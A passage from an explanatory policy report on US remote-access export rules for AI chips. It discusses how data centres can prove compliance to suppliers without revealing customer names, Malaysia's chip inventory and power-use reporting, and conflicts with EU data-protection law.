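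A supplier could use information about a neocloud's customers to its own advantage. Nvidia rents out computing power as well as selling chips, so it could offer a neocloud's largest customers a lower price. A server maker that knew a neocloud had just promised 5,000 H100s to a new customer could charge more for them, because the neocloud would need them urgently.

Information given to a supplier may also reach the government. The US Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its "direct or indirect sales" to Megaspeed, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). A data centre should assume that BIS could likewise request the records its supplier holds on it.

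The rule may not require a full customer list. According to Jones Day, suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers are restricted companies, which the data centre could answer without naming any of them. But a supplier that accepts a bare "no" takes a legal risk if there are warning signs, so it will tend to ask for more. Three arrangements could limit what it sees:

| Arrangement | Who sees the customers' names | What the supplier receives | Main weakness |
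|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | The auditor | A signed total of the TPP available to restricted companies | The data centre may choose a lenient auditor |
| Report to government only | BIS or the local government | A receipt | The supplier still doesn't know the answer |
| Separate compliance team | A few of the supplier's employees | Permission for its sales staff to ship | Sales staff may still get the information |

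An independent audit is probably the best of these for a large data centre. The auditor could examine contracts and ownership records, then certify that restricted companies had access to, say, 6.3 million TPP on 1 March. The supplier would learn that the total was below the 12 million threshold without learning who the customers were. The alleged "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case shows why BIS should approve the auditors and be able to inspect their work.

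Reporting only to BIS would keep the list from commercial rivals, but foreign customers might object more to the American government seeing it than to Nvidia seeing it. BIS would also have to confirm that a receipt satisfies the supplier's duty, because otherwise a cautious supplier would ask for the names anyway.

### One data centre, several governments

The American rule binds whoever possesses the chips, so a data centre in Malaysia that has them must obey American export law as well as Malaysian law.

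In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister announced a plan to make data centres disclose their accelerator imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The plan adds to the country's 2025 permit requirement for chip exports and transit.

Together, these rules could give Malaysia a rough inventory. Imports minus permitted exports would show how many chips should be in the country, and inspectors could check that figure against power use. A data centre that had imported 10,000 H100s should draw about 10 megawatts when they are busy. If it drew a steady 5 megawatts, inspectors would have reason to ask about the rest of the chips, though these might be idle or still in boxes. An inventory like this might have exposed the gap in Megaspeed's inventory earlier.

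The Malaysian measures concern where chips are, while the American remote-access rule concerns who uses them. The two don't contradict each other, but an operator may have to report the same hardware several times. An operator sending a faulty H100 server to Singapore for repair could need both a Malaysian export permit and an American licence. The two governments could reduce the duplication by accepting one report and sharing it, if Malaysia were willing to give BIS that much information about its companies.

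In the European Union, the main conflict is over personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people, so it usually allows an operator in Frankfurt to disclose how many chips a corporate customer rents. But the names and nationalities of the customer's owners are personal data. A company may process such data to meet a legal obligation only if the obligation comes from EU law or the law of a member state. An American export rule doesn't meet that condition, so the operator would need another legal ground, such as its legitimate interests, as well as safeguards for sending the data to the United States.

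American law makes little allowance for operators whose local law prevents them from answering a chip supplier's questions, because even an inability to answer is a red flag for the supplier. An operator that obeys its own country's privacy law could therefore lose its supply of chips.

No known EU or UK law requires companies that rent out computing power to identify customers who train large AI models. The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on those who develop, supply or use AI, rather than on the companies whose chips they rent. The nearest European equivalent to Malaysia's plan is an EU rule that has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use since 2024. About 500 H100s would reach that level, but the operator doesn't have to say who uses the chips.

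An operator in Frankfurt that collects the names of its customers' owners for this purpose would therefore do so mainly because of American law. It could reduce the conflict by having an auditor in the EU examine the names and by sending its supplier only the TPP total.
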